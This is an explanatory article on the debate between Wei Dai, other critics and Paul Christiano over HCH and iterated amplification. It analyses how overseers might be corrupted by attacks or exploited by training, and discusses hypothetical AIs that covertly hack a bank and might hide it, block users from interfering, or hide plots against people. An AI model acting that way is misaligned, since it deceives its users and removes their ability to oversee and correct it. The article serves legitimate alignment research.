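# Wei Dai and other critics versus Paul Christiano on HCH and iterated amplification

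## What did Christiano propose, and what did his critics doubt?

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems that are more capable than people and still try to do what people want. A person works with many copies of an AI assistant to train a somewhat better assistant. Copies of the better assistant then help the person train the next one, and so on. Paul Christiano developed the scheme from 2016 on, for much of that time at OpenAI. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, by the time the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed him. The scheme is based on a thought experiment called HCH, an imagined tree of people who consult copies of themselves.

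People argued over whether this would work mostly in comment threads on Christiano's blog, ai-alignment.com, and on three forums. LessWrong covers reasoning and AI, the Alignment Forum is its specialist companion, and the EA Forum is where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do good. Wei Dai was one of the most persistent critics. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai had written for internet mailing lists since 1994, beginning with the Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, and for LessWrong since 2009.

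Christiano defined HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a blog post of January 29, 2016. Dai commented on the blog, and in 2017 he and Christiano also argued on the EA Forum. That October, Christiano compared his scheme to a Go-playing program in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). By February 28, 2018, Issa Rice had compiled a *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a long critique that same year. Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views after Zhu had corrected serious errors in earlier drafts. From November 2018, the blog posts were republished as a sequence on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where commenters raised new arguments. Other writers were still producing guides to the proposal in late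 2020.

### HCH

The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym. Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, without limit. If H(Q, M) stands for Hugh's answer to question Q when he may consult M, then HCH is a solution of the equation

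HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

Arithmetic shows how answers pass between copies. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that tested such ideas, uses the subquestion "What is 300 × 5,019?" Suppose Hugh needs 302 × 5,019 and cannot work it out in one step. He asks one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 2 × 5,019. The second copy answers 10,038 without asking anyone else. The first asks a further copy for 3 × 5,019, gets 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. Hugh adds the two results and gets 1,515,738. No one in the tree does anything harder than a line of arithmetic. Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, described the same pattern for a mathematical conjecture. Hugh sees that three lemmas would settle the conjecture, and a copy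 working on one of them splits it into three smaller lemmas. Each copy returns a proof, a disproof or an admission of failure to whoever asked.

Hugh has to answer what he can and ask the machine only about smaller questions. If he passes each question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. Another commenter, cousin_it, raised a worse possibility. The equation may have many solutions, and one might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes any human who reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when the chain of questions never ends, and that somebody would have to rule out bad solutions.

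cousin_it also asked what a finite tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of getting from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it's answer was that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

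Christiano's guess assumed that the copies could use pointers, references to data that a copy can pass along without reading the data in full. Pointers belong to a richer version of the idea, called Strong HCH. In the basic version, which Zhu calls weak HCH, copies only pass questions down the tree and answers back up, so the tree may prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. In Strong HCH, the copies can also message one another and keep shared records. They can then compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can compute, and the shape of the tree no longer limits them. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. No single copy could take in the whole list, but a copy can handle pointers to parts of it. Zhu thought Strong HCH might even let people who know no calculus design a rocket, with knowledge building up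 in the shared records and each person acting rather like an ant in a colony, but admitted to being hazy about the details. Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong version while most readers still meant the weak one, which made the discussion more confusing.

### Amplification and distillation

Because nobody can assemble unlimited copies of a person, iterated amplification is an attempt to get something comparable from machine learning. Christiano explained it through AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go without human games. As he describes it, the program learns two functions of the board position: p, which predicts the move it will eventually choose, and v, which predicts who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to guide which continuations it explores. This search finds better moves than p does alone, and p is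 then trained to predict the search's outcome directly. A better p makes the next search stronger, so the target for training p keeps improving.

In Christiano's scheme a general assistant takes the place of p, and a person who calls on many copies of the assistant takes the place of the search. Call the person H and the first assistant A₀. In the amplification step, H receives a task, splits it up, hands the pieces to copies of A₀ and combines what comes back. The group is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than A₀. In the distillation step, developers train a new model, A₁, to do quickly what the group does slowly. H then works with copies of A₁, and that group oversees the training of A₂. In general,

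Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

The overseer is whoever's judgement trains the next model. At first this is a person, and later it is a person with many assistants. To see how fast the models' abilities could grow, suppose each overseer consults two copies of the latest model, A₀ contributes nothing, and distillation loses nothing. A₁ then does the work of one person, A₂ of three, A₃ of seven, and Aₙ of 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty rounds would give a model that does the work of more than a million people. Real distillation does lose something, but Zhu sees this loss as useful. Each new model should be stronger than the last but much weaker than the group that trains it, so that the group can still check its work.

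Iterated amplification differs from AlphaGo Zero in two ways. First, every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play, so the program always has a real result to learn from. When the commenter Charlie Steiner raised this point, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. OpenAI similarly says that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, whereas iterated amplification has to build one. It starts with small tasks and moves to larger ones, which humans break into pieces the previous model can solve. Second, Christiano wrote that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, so iterated amplification needs a way of amplifying that does.

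A trained assistant also differs from HCH. Zhu warned against picturing humans in the boxes of the tree, because in practice the boxes would hold AI assistants. No model in the process thinks like a tree, either. The distilled model is an ordinary product of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can reason in whatever way earned approval. Only the group at work during amplification looks much like HCH. Zhu wanted to say that the model reasons in ways an HCH would approve of, but admitted to not fully understanding what that meant.

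According to Zhu, imitation mainly gives each new model a starting point, and the case for its alignment depends on the rest of the training. Many readers instead took the whole scheme to be repeated imitation, in which small errors would pile up over a hundred rounds of copying the group and enlarging it. In the rest of the training, the overseer rewards actions it approves of, roughly as if rating each from 1 to 5, and questions the model about its reasons. At random intervals it audits the answers very thoroughly and severely punishes any sign of subversion. Separate "red teams" look for situations that might tempt the model to misbehave. Christiano also thought going beyond imitation could make the system more capable. In his 2016 post he distinguished a version of HCH that predicts what the human would say from one that maximizes the human's evaluation, and guessed that only the second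 could match the full ability of the underlying learning algorithm.

The proposal depends heavily on the audits. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees the model's explanations will match its actual reasoning. The hope is that honesty will be the easiest way to earn reward, as it is for a company with a strict enough auditor. That works only if the auditor can understand the model's reasoning, and Zhu lists extracting comprehensible information from that reasoning among the major open problems. A commenter on the FAQ found a related gap in the step from one round to the next. An overseer that performs well on average and never works against the user may still fail to spot a new model that does. The argument therefore requires the further assumption that the overseer can detect such models in every round.

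### Aligned, corrigible and competitive

Christiano uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. An AI is aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* presents this as one of the simplest definitions in use. The definition doesn't cover competence, so an assistant that books a flight to the wrong Portland because it misunderstood the request is still aligned.

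A corrigible AI, in Christiano's usage, does its best to help the user stay informed, in control and able to correct it. An AI that correctly pursued someone's long-term values might take power away from that person for the time being, and Christiano once described such a system as aligned but not corrigible. He wants corrigibility because his proposal relies on a long chain of delegation. If one well-meaning assistant instructs another, and so on through a hundred layers, the last may have a badly distorted idea of what the user cares about. A corrigible assistant would notice its uncertainty and ask. Zhu reports Christiano's intuition that corrigibility has a simple core that people can teach, and that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so. Corrigibility could then strengthen from round to round, while a detailed picture of human values would become less accurate. Christiano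 accepts that this intuition may be false, and says he would then be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

Christiano's goal is AI assistants of any level of power that only try to help their operators and are competitive with unaligned AI. Competitiveness matters because developers in a race might otherwise choose the unsafe alternative. Zhu says plainly that the assistants need not be able to prevent nuclear war or dictatorship, make centuries' worth of philosophical progress, bargain with distant superintelligences, or solve the problem of specifying human values. They should help with such things about as much as a large team of competent people would, but faster and more cheaply. To the complaint that this might still end in a world run by philosophically incompetent humans who waste most of the future's value, Zhu replies "Sure, maybe", and adds that this would be better than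 extinction. Some of the apparent disagreement between Dai and Christiano is about whether such a limited goal is acceptable.

### The 2017 exchange

MIRI's researchers were looking for a principled theory of how a reliable agent should reason. In 2017 the head of technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, assessed their research in an EA Forum post and thought it about 75% likely that teaching AI to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising. That view drew heavily on Christiano's writing.

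Dai thought it was too early to compare Christiano's approach with MIRI's. He called Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but worried that it looked better than MIRI's only because it was less "mature" and had received less criticism. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. People at MIRI had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on the approach who could answer objections in public. Each reader might find one problem, decide it wasn't so bad, and never learn of the others.

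Christiano accepted the basic point. He replied that his proposal made up for some of the missing scrutiny by being concrete, since he was already writing pseudocode and code that people could criticize. He also expected many of the proposal's difficulties to reappear in MIRI's program, which would need reliable learning and a way to break thinking into small steps. Dai did not see how the claim about small steps followed. He argued that a theory of how an agent with well-defined values can improve itself would not tell a group of short-lived humans, who do not know their own values, how to divide up an arbitrary task safely. He also noted that Christiano had added a comment to one of his own March 2016 posts admitting that robust learning might not be possible.

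Dai argued that outsiders should limit their confidence in the scheme until more people had tried to break it. He had not found a fatal flaw, but his argument did not depend on one. Christiano's answer about concreteness only partly addresses this argument, because code makes criticism easier but does not ensure that anyone does it.

Dai's one specific worry in that thread was that an AI whose cautious overseer forbids a powerful but dangerous technique might struggle to compete with one whose makers allow it. He returned to this in January 2019, in a comment on the AlphaGo Zero post, arguing that developers who optimize only for efficiency will probably achieve more of it than those who must also ensure safety. Christiano put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Dai welcomed the number and asked whether it covered all existential risks or only misaligned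 AI, and whether "fine" meant survival or something close to the best possible future.

Critics repeatedly raised three other doubts. The first was that a clever enough argument or threat might corrupt the overseer. Christiano proposed two defenses: security amplification, which combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any member, and low-bandwidth oversight, which shows each overseer only very small inputs. But these defenses might also shut out the human knowledge that made the overseer worth consulting. The second doubt was that a system that extends people's judgement may also extend their mistakes, since people have confused values and no agreed account of how philosophy makes progress, the subject of metaphilosophy. The third, which Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, was that many copies that each think for a day may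 never add up to one capable and aligned mind.

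## Can the overseer be protected from corruption without losing human knowledge?

The overseer in iterated amplification can go wrong by accident or because of something it reads, and copying the overseer helps only with accidents. As an example of an accident, Christiano says that on one day in every million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him decide by majority vote and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same day is about three in a trillion. He uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining fairly reliable agents into a more reliable group, and thinks it is probably achievable.

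Attacks are harder to deal with. Christiano uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop being cooperative, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. If a clever argument would persuade Christiano to sabotage the work, it would also persuade ten copies of him, so having the copies vote doesn't help.

### Breaking questions into safe pieces

Security amplification relies on the idea that a large group can answer a complicated question without showing the whole of it to anyone. Suppose the complexity of every question can be measured, and the group can keep splitting questions until it reaches foundational questions of complexity k⁰, which are too simple to split. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The scheme requires kᴬ > k⁰, so that all the foundational questions are safe. The group can then break any question of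 complexity kᴬ or more into pieces below kᴬ, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than kᴬ. If developers build groups out of groups, the simplest attack should become increasingly complex until no feasible attack remains.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, or ask about something that happened to him. Half of the time, he makes up a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with question Q. Its complexity is

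k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, a question he would pick one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and rarer questions are more complex.

The argument depends on the half of the time that goes to subquestions. "When did this event happen?" might come up in deciding whether the event was a cause of the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or in answering many other questions. If every question has N subquestions, then for a particular subquestion Q′

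µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers all the questions Qᵢ that give rise to Q′. The subquestion is therefore simpler than a parent question that contributes no more than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵. Someone who sees only the subquestion must then be left with about 32 equally likely guesses at the parent, which means that each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original.

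Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected to find a better one. The derivation shows how the pieces can be more commonplace than the whole, but not that commonplace questions are harmless. For that he relied on testing. A person who generates a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so 100 million (10⁸) random questions would take 500 person-years. But Christiano suspected that testers who put a little effort into looking for trouble would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would cut the work to between six months and 50 years for one person. He would have been surprised if the search turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and did not know where in between the attacks would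 start.

### High and low bandwidth

Meta-execution, Christiano's procedure for splitting questions up, builds on Strong HCH and its pointers to unread data. Every question, fact or document becomes a message, a piece of text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. A long document becomes a tree of messages, and at first an agent sees only the root. It can follow a pointer, create another agent, send an agent a message, or finish by replying. These actions all draw on a fixed budget of, say, a billion operations. An agent that has answered a question counts as a new agent, and the original remains available with no memory of the exchange.

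William Saunders realized that people had two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who gets between 15 minutes and a day to read a task in ordinary language and decide how to delegate it. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a limited set, including both the original task and the answers from other copies. Christiano's range for the size of that set, 10⁸ to 10³⁰, allows only very short inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and 10²⁸ possible seven-word phrases, so the range corresponds to about two to seven arbitrary words. Typical English is more predictable, and Saunders estimated that the same range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of it.

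Saunders pointed out that with so few inputs, one could record what the human does with each of them and replace the human with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a task could be done by repeatedly consulting such a table should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it. Saunders concluded that people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn that explicit version instead of learning to reason from humans. He also warned that readers might find the scheme plausible because they were imagining the high-bandwidth version, and then count Christiano's confidence as further support, though it was mostly about the low-bandwidth version.

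The case for low bandwidth is that an overseer who reads whole tasks can also read a whole attack and pass it on to other copies. Saunders noted that the more copies work on a problem, the more likely one is to become corrupted. An adversary could also plant a corrupting input. Tiny inputs are supposed to keep attacks out, but they also exclude much of what a person would normally use to do the task.

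### Dai's translator

Dai thought this restriction might have a very serious drawback, which he illustrated with translation. Someone fluent in two languages can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, because the knowledge is stored in the brain's connections and they can access it only by looking at sentences. If nobody in the group sees a whole sentence, the group can't use that knowledge.

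Christiano accepted this and proposed to go on breaking tasks down anyway. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might retain no French and have to fall back on advice such as consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He cared about whether this overseer was still universal, meaning that enough copies with enough time could reach any level of ability. A universal group could in principle relearn French from the outside world.

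In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argued that the abilities meant to keep the system safe might be lost in the same way. Dividing up a task requires understanding the request. Sentences are often ambiguous in ways that a person with a shallow grasp of the language doesn't notice, so an overseer who sees only fragments will be too literal without realizing it. Corrigibility, as Dai understood the term, also takes tacit knowledge. When he tried to observe himself being corrigible, he found that he built a model of the user from everything he knew about that person and about people in general. He used the model to interpret the request, then looked for an action that balanced the request against the user's morals and, above all, kept the user in control. He could not have written down most of the knowledge and judgment involved.

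Relearning these things from outside would not obviously help. If the system consults other humans in large chunks, it may corrupt them and then learn a corrupted version of corrigibility. If it consults them in small chunks, it won't get all the information it needs. And if the low-level agents contribute little more than literal-minded obedience, Dai did not see what advantage they had over using machine learning directly. He therefore saw no clear way for an AI to learn corrigibility safely.

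Christiano thought people underestimated how much a group could recover by breaking a task down. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what is in an image the judge cannot see. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with a claim about two lines meeting at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may check. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a group could follow the same chain in reverse to classify the image. For translation, he suggested first turning the source text into a representation of its meaning. The group would try every way of cutting a sentence in two, list the plausible meanings of each part, and ask which combinations made sense.

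Dai replied with a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano sketched how the procedure would find one reading and said it would have to go "a lot deeper" to find the other. Dai also noted that this way of translating relies on linguistics. Machine learning could already translate by then, but as far as he knew it could not learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. A group might be able to do a task in principle while the trained model failed to learn an intermediate skill. His other example was predicting the properties of molecules, where learning to simulate quantum mechanics step by step seems much harder than learning to predict one property. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction. In such cases the system would have to use opaque rules that happen to work, and someone would need a separate argument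 that they were safe.

Correcting errors is another difficulty. If a customer complains about a bad translation, an ordinary neural network can adjust all its connections a little, but a group of low-bandwidth overseers has a huge tree of small judgments, and Dai could not see how it would find the ones responsible. Saunders suggested tracing the error back through the tree, asking at each point which input would have led to a better answer. Christiano didn't expect to use such a mechanism, and preferred to add the failure to a store of experience that later decisions could draw on.

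### The hacked bank

Much of the argument in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* was about what counts as a failure of corrigibility. Dai imagined a user asking an AI to make some money. The AI hacks into a bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. Saunders counted this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI had relied too heavily on a rough model of the user's morals and had not asked for clarification.

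Christiano called the hack a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He thought an honest mistake of this kind was easy enough to avoid and not severe enough to stop the system from improving. He hoped that a sufficiently corrigible and competent AI would be in a "basin of attraction" around good outcomes, where the user keeps correcting its mistakes. But the user may never find out about a hack that leaves no trace, so his reply works only if the AI volunteers what it has done, or knows enough about people to guess that they would object.

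Christiano himself described a subtler case. Suppose the group divides "What should I do?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" Answering the second question means finding the best way to satisfy an account of the user's values that may be mistaken, and that way might include stopping the user from interfering. This can happen even when both steps look harmless and every member is trying to help. Christiano recommended asking instead what to do in light of one's best guess about the user's values. Someone who remembers that it is only a guess has a reason to check with the user. Even when the user only wants toast, the group should ask for the fastest corrigible way to make it.

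Both Dai and Saunders had misread the example. Dai had assumed that any sensible account of someone's values would include uncertainty about them, and guessed that more than 80% of readers were also confused. Christiano conceded the point, and added that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. This is a problem for the low-bandwidth version. Someone who reads the whole plan might notice that its steps add up to something bad, but a person who sees a few words at a time needs a rule for spotting this, and nobody had written one.

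### Human transistors

Saunders thought that preparation might make up for the overseer's small inputs, because researchers could train the overseer for as long as they liked beforehand. They could write a manual on how to divide tasks corrigibly and have red teams look for questions that cause mistakes. On this view, the question is whether a community of AI researchers with plenty of time could train someone to find an ambiguity with the help of many assistants, not whether a person with 15 minutes would notice it.

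Dai answered that a person who follows such a manual is no longer using human judgment. If the instructions are detailed enough to model users and detect ambiguity from tiny inputs, he argued, the overseers are "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm, and the researchers might as well program a computer. Christiano gave two reasons for using the scheme anyway. Even on small inputs, people can express much more than hand-written code can. More importantly, researchers might find an algorithm that works but is far too slow, and amplification and distillation could turn it into something competitive. Dai pointed out that the second case doesn't need a human overseer. Christiano didn't treat this as a problem. If amplification worked, he saw about a 50% chance that it would rely on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and the same chance that it would rely on a messy core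 learned from humans.

On roughly half of the paths to success Christiano saw, the explicit core would take the place of human tacit knowledge. Dai's challenge is strongest against the other half, where the core has to come from people who can see almost no information.

Partway through the thread, Dai wrote that he had "seriously misunderstood" Christiano's use of "corrigibility". He had thought it required near-human skill at modeling the user and detecting ambiguity. Christiano meant only that the AI does its best to help in this way, however limited its abilities. In Dai's defense, Christiano's post on the subject had said that a corrigible agent helps the user make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Christiano accepted that his post was unclear. He called Dai's argument a reasonable response to his public writing and "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current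 best guess about how amplification could work.

The narrower definition allows an overseer with poor knowledge of people to count as corrigible, but it doesn't improve that knowledge. Christiano hoped to find a core that avoids incorrigible optimization from the start and gets better at modeling the user as amplification proceeds. Dai wanted to know how much an impoverished overseer could safely learn about helping people, and whether that would be enough to attract users and protect their interests against competitors' AIs. He argued that an assistant that can't model its user as well as a typical human can must either refuse many requests or make more mistakes. Christiano didn't think such an assistant would necessarily be more dangerous than a human one, since modeling the user is only one of many things that affect safety.

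Liam Donovan, another commenter, thought that Dai's analogy might apply even to the narrow definition. People might intuitively recognize many deceptive actions that an early low-bandwidth system would reward. He proposed an experiment in which a malicious expert recommends ways of seizing influence in a simulated environment, and a meta-execution tree has to catch every one without seeing the context. He was told that nobody planned to run it. The two sides could have learned more from such a test than from further argument over definitions.

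### When training looks for the weak spot

In a comment on Christiano's post about reward engineering, the design of reward functions for AI, Dai raised a different security problem. Training can exploit an overseer without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning tries out behavior and strengthens whatever the overseer rates highly. If an odd line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment and gets a very high rating, training will favor models that think that way. Such a model need not intend to deceive anyone, so an overseer who inspects its reasoning for hostile plans may find none.

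Christiano suggested keeping the model close to one trained by imitation, but his main answer was that the overseer's weaknesses need fixing in any case. He argued that a competitive system must be able to search through many actions for the one with the best rating, and that the people in the group also do some searching. Dai thought that a search run by the overseer was likely to be safer, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to try and which to avoid, whereas the training process follows rules fixed in advance. When Christiano said that he mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification, Dai replied that meta-execution resembles programming and can introduce its own bugs. Christiano had written that security amplification removes only the vulnerabilities that come from the human and leaves those that come from learning.

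Hubinger (2020), a research fellow at MIRI, compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, including iterated amplification. In his exchange with Dai, he was more hopeful. He argued that if an attack takes a certain number of training steps to develop, an amplified version of an earlier model can inspect the models produced along the way, and developers can retrain from just before the attack began to develop. The overseer doesn't have to understand everything, because if it is unsure whether a model is acceptable, developers can train the model to be more transparent. Hubinger also expected the training process to be much dumber than the model, so that the worst attacks would come from the model itself.

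Dai objected that a dumb process with enough computing power can find every weakness. He added that the overseer is weak in the early rounds, and that the scheme is designed to exploit better training methods, which might not stay dumb. Hubinger withdrew the word "dumb" and said he needed to assume only that training is slow and continuous. Dai doubted that too, since a future algorithm might predict where training was heading and jump straight there. For the early rounds, Hubinger relied on people with good tools for understanding simple models. Dai pointed out that this assumed a high-bandwidth overseer, and Hubinger said that a low-bandwidth one seemed unlikely to be competitive.

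Hubinger and Dai turned out to have been discussing different training schemes. Hubinger assumed that the model would learn its answers by imitating the amplified overseer, with a separate signal rewarding it for being transparent. Dai believed that Christiano and Ought planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers as well, which lets training exploit many more flaws. Hubinger mostly agreed that this was harder, and said he was more skeptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. Dai concluded that Hubinger had been addressing an easier problem. Christiano chose the harder one because, if reinforcement learning adds anything to what imitation can achieve, he did not see how a system trained without it could be competitive.

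## Can the scheme handle philosophical questions and flawed human values?

Even an uncorrupted overseer may not know what people really value. An AI built by amplification would still have to work this out. In the 2018 thread on corrigibility, Dai asked Christiano how such an AI would represent a person's values and how it would discover that it had them wrong.

Christiano expected the system to improvise its account of what a user values. One entry might be that in situations of type x the user mostly cares about y, but that this could change if the AI could influence z. The term z could stand for a large tree of further notes, covering everything the system would use to judge whether an action affects conscious experience. Dai observed that the standard theory of value, expected utility theory, doesn't cover much of this. It ranks actions by their average value across possible outcomes,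 but it doesn't explain how to revise an account of someone's values or how to act on a half-finished one. He asked whether people would need to develop a better theory first, whether the system would develop one before it began learning values, or whether it would manage without one. Christiano thought it would manage without one. He said that people also start with informal ideas about what matters and make them more precise over time, and that the AI would be in a similar position.

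Dai had guessed that Christiano would say this. In the comment that set out the three options, he had argued that at some point the system ought to realize it can't blindly trust its improvisations. It would then have to judge whether its way of learning values was any good, a philosophical task that it would need some grasp of metaphilosophy to do well. People sometimes notice that their picture of what matters is wrong and replace it with a better one, but nobody can write down how they do it. Part of the ability may lie in how experience changes the connections in a brain, and a procedure made of small, explicit steps might never capture that.

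He separated two risks. Early on, the AI may be worse than a person at learning values, because people already have expectations about one another, partly inherited and partly learned over a lifetime. Later, it may be worse than people at improving its own method. It might make the method worse, find no change it can be confident in, or improve far more slowly than technology advances, and it might not notice. Since the two risks are independent, good early performance would not show that the system could be trusted later.

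Christiano answered that iterated amplification doesn't have to solve the later problem, because the AI can admit ignorance or hand the question to another process. He wanted an AI that could "sit down with us and have a coherent conversation about this risk" and act sensibly given its limits. He also doubted that these two risks were special. An AI might also lack a good understanding of how to negotiate treaties, write laws or anticipate problems five years ahead, so by Dai's way of counting there would be thousands of independent risks.

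Dai thought most of those abilities had substitutes. An AI that is good at planning toward goals could work out how to govern, and evolution had no particular reason to make humans good at writing laws for large societies. But planning requires goals, so it depends on having learned values correctly, and reasoning from first principles depends on metaphilosophy. Failures in value learning or metaphilosophy would therefore spread to many other areas. He also pointed out that an AI has to recognize its ignorance before it can admit it. Christiano agreed that this could be hard, but saw no reason to predict systematic overconfidence. He argued that an AI that behaved reasonably in the short run would already have to be sophisticated enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence. That is plausible for mistakes that resemble ones the AI has met before, but Dai was worried about a mistake in the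 standard the AI uses to recognize mistakes.

### A core of reasoning

The small "core" of reasoning that Christiano hoped to find would need to be able to postpone philosophical questions and make progress on them later, rather than contain the answers. Finding it would therefore look a lot like solving metaphilosophy. He also criticized MIRI's research for starting with problems such as decision theory, since he thought a successful system must be able to defer that kind of thinking. Dai defended MIRI's priorities on the grounds that MIRI hoped to build a limited AI, use it to stabilize the world, and then solve the remaining problems at leisure.

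If people can write such a core down, they have already done much of the metaphilosophy Dai was asking for. If the AI has to learn it from humans, which Christiano considered about as likely, the part they can't put into words has the same problem as Dai's translator. Christiano also granted that even a good core would leave open whether people can think for a long time without their values drifting.

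### What counts as a failure of alignment

The two men also disagreed about which failures the word "alignment" should cover. Their main example was mindcrime, the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. Suppose an AI doesn't realize that its user would object to simulations detailed enough to contain suffering minds, and so it runs them. Christiano said this was not a failure of alignment, because the AI was trying to do what the user wanted and made a moral error. By contrast, an AI that plots to kill everyone is misaligned, because it knows that people object and hides the plot for that reason.

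Dai asked how badly an AI could misunderstand the user's wishes and still count as trying to do what the user wants. He suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, given infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano rejected this because infinite computing power would remove the problems they were discussing, such as an AI's imperfect model of people. He also didn't want to define alignment as whatever leads to good long-term outcomes, because that would include knowing the physics needed to avoid a catastrophic experiment.

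Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, preferred to define alignment more widely, as using advanced AI for ambitious things without inadvertently causing anything terrible. On this definition, if the developers make a moral error by their own standards, an aligned system should keep that error from automatically becoming a catastrophe. Christiano asked which of several possible disasters Bensinger would count as alignment problems. In one, the AI runs simulations that people would later regard as catastrophic suffering. In another, it develops too slowly because it misses a moral argument for speed, and half the value of the universe is lost. In a third, it gives in to a threat to blow up the world when, on reflection, people would have wanted it to refuse. Christiano counted none of these as alignment problems, because people would face them whether or not they built AI. But he said it would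 probably be an alignment failure if an AI took control away from people and then never managed to resolve such questions.

Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, thought that an AI with good intentions would make mistakes like these by default, because it would not reliably recognize when a decision is important. He called an AI "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its user would consider an action high-impact, the AI classifies it as high-impact with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. An AI without this ability won't know when to check with the user. To acquire it, the AI has to generalize from training examples to situations unlike any it has seen, and Zhu believed it would generalize as a person does only if it represented the world as a person does. He thought this was necessary for open-ended tasks but not for narrow work such as playing Go or proving theorems.

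Zhu first said that corrigibility depends on this ability. Christiano disagreed, because an AI that overlooks a morally important decision is making a mistake, not being incorrigible. Zhu then restated the claim as saying that without the ability, even a corrigible AI would be unsafe. That settled the wording, but they still disagreed. Christiano thought that simple signs, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources, would usually tell an AI when to ask. In his view, it takes great sophistication to know which binding agreements are good, but very little to see that an agreement constraining all one's future behavior is a big deal. He accused Zhu of imagining an AI that was brilliant in some ways and "implausibly dumb in others", worse than existing machine learning at predicting what people would find catastrophic.

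Dai didn't find such an AI implausible. Nobody had shown that splitting up tasks works equally well in every field. The scheme also depends on both task-splitting and machine learning, so the AI would be weak in any field where either worked poorly.

This is partly a dispute about words. Dai feared that readers who had learned the wider meaning of "alignment" from MIRI would assume that "an approach to alignment" solved more problems than Christiano intended. Christiano could remove that risk with a disclaimer, and he was willing to make easy changes. The dispute about priorities is harder to settle. Christiano thought that catastrophes caused by well-meaning AIs making subtle mistakes were rare, and a much smaller problem than AIs that don't try to help. Zhu expected such catastrophes by default. Neither had data, and Christiano's last request to Zhu was for an example of such a mistake.

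### When the user's values go wrong

In late 2018 Dai argued that AI designers shouldn't assume that people are safe. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and some inputs can be designed to fool them. He saw no reason to think human values were different. An AI that was trying to help could corrupt its users by accident, by giving them so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that their moral development couldn't keep up. Other people's AIs could also corrupt those users on purpose.

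A commenter objected that instinct protects people from the dangers of reflection, since a grand theory may lead them to support mass murder even though they instinctively feel it is wrong. Dai answered with a future computer game in which creatures who seem sentient evolve by accident. He asked whether it would be all right to shut the game down after saving it, and whether it matters if the player never plans to resume it or if identical copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy. People's instincts are unprepared for these questions. Always leaving the game on isn't a safe answer, because it might waste resources that could create more value if used differently. Dai later decided that people should use instinct and reflection to check each other.

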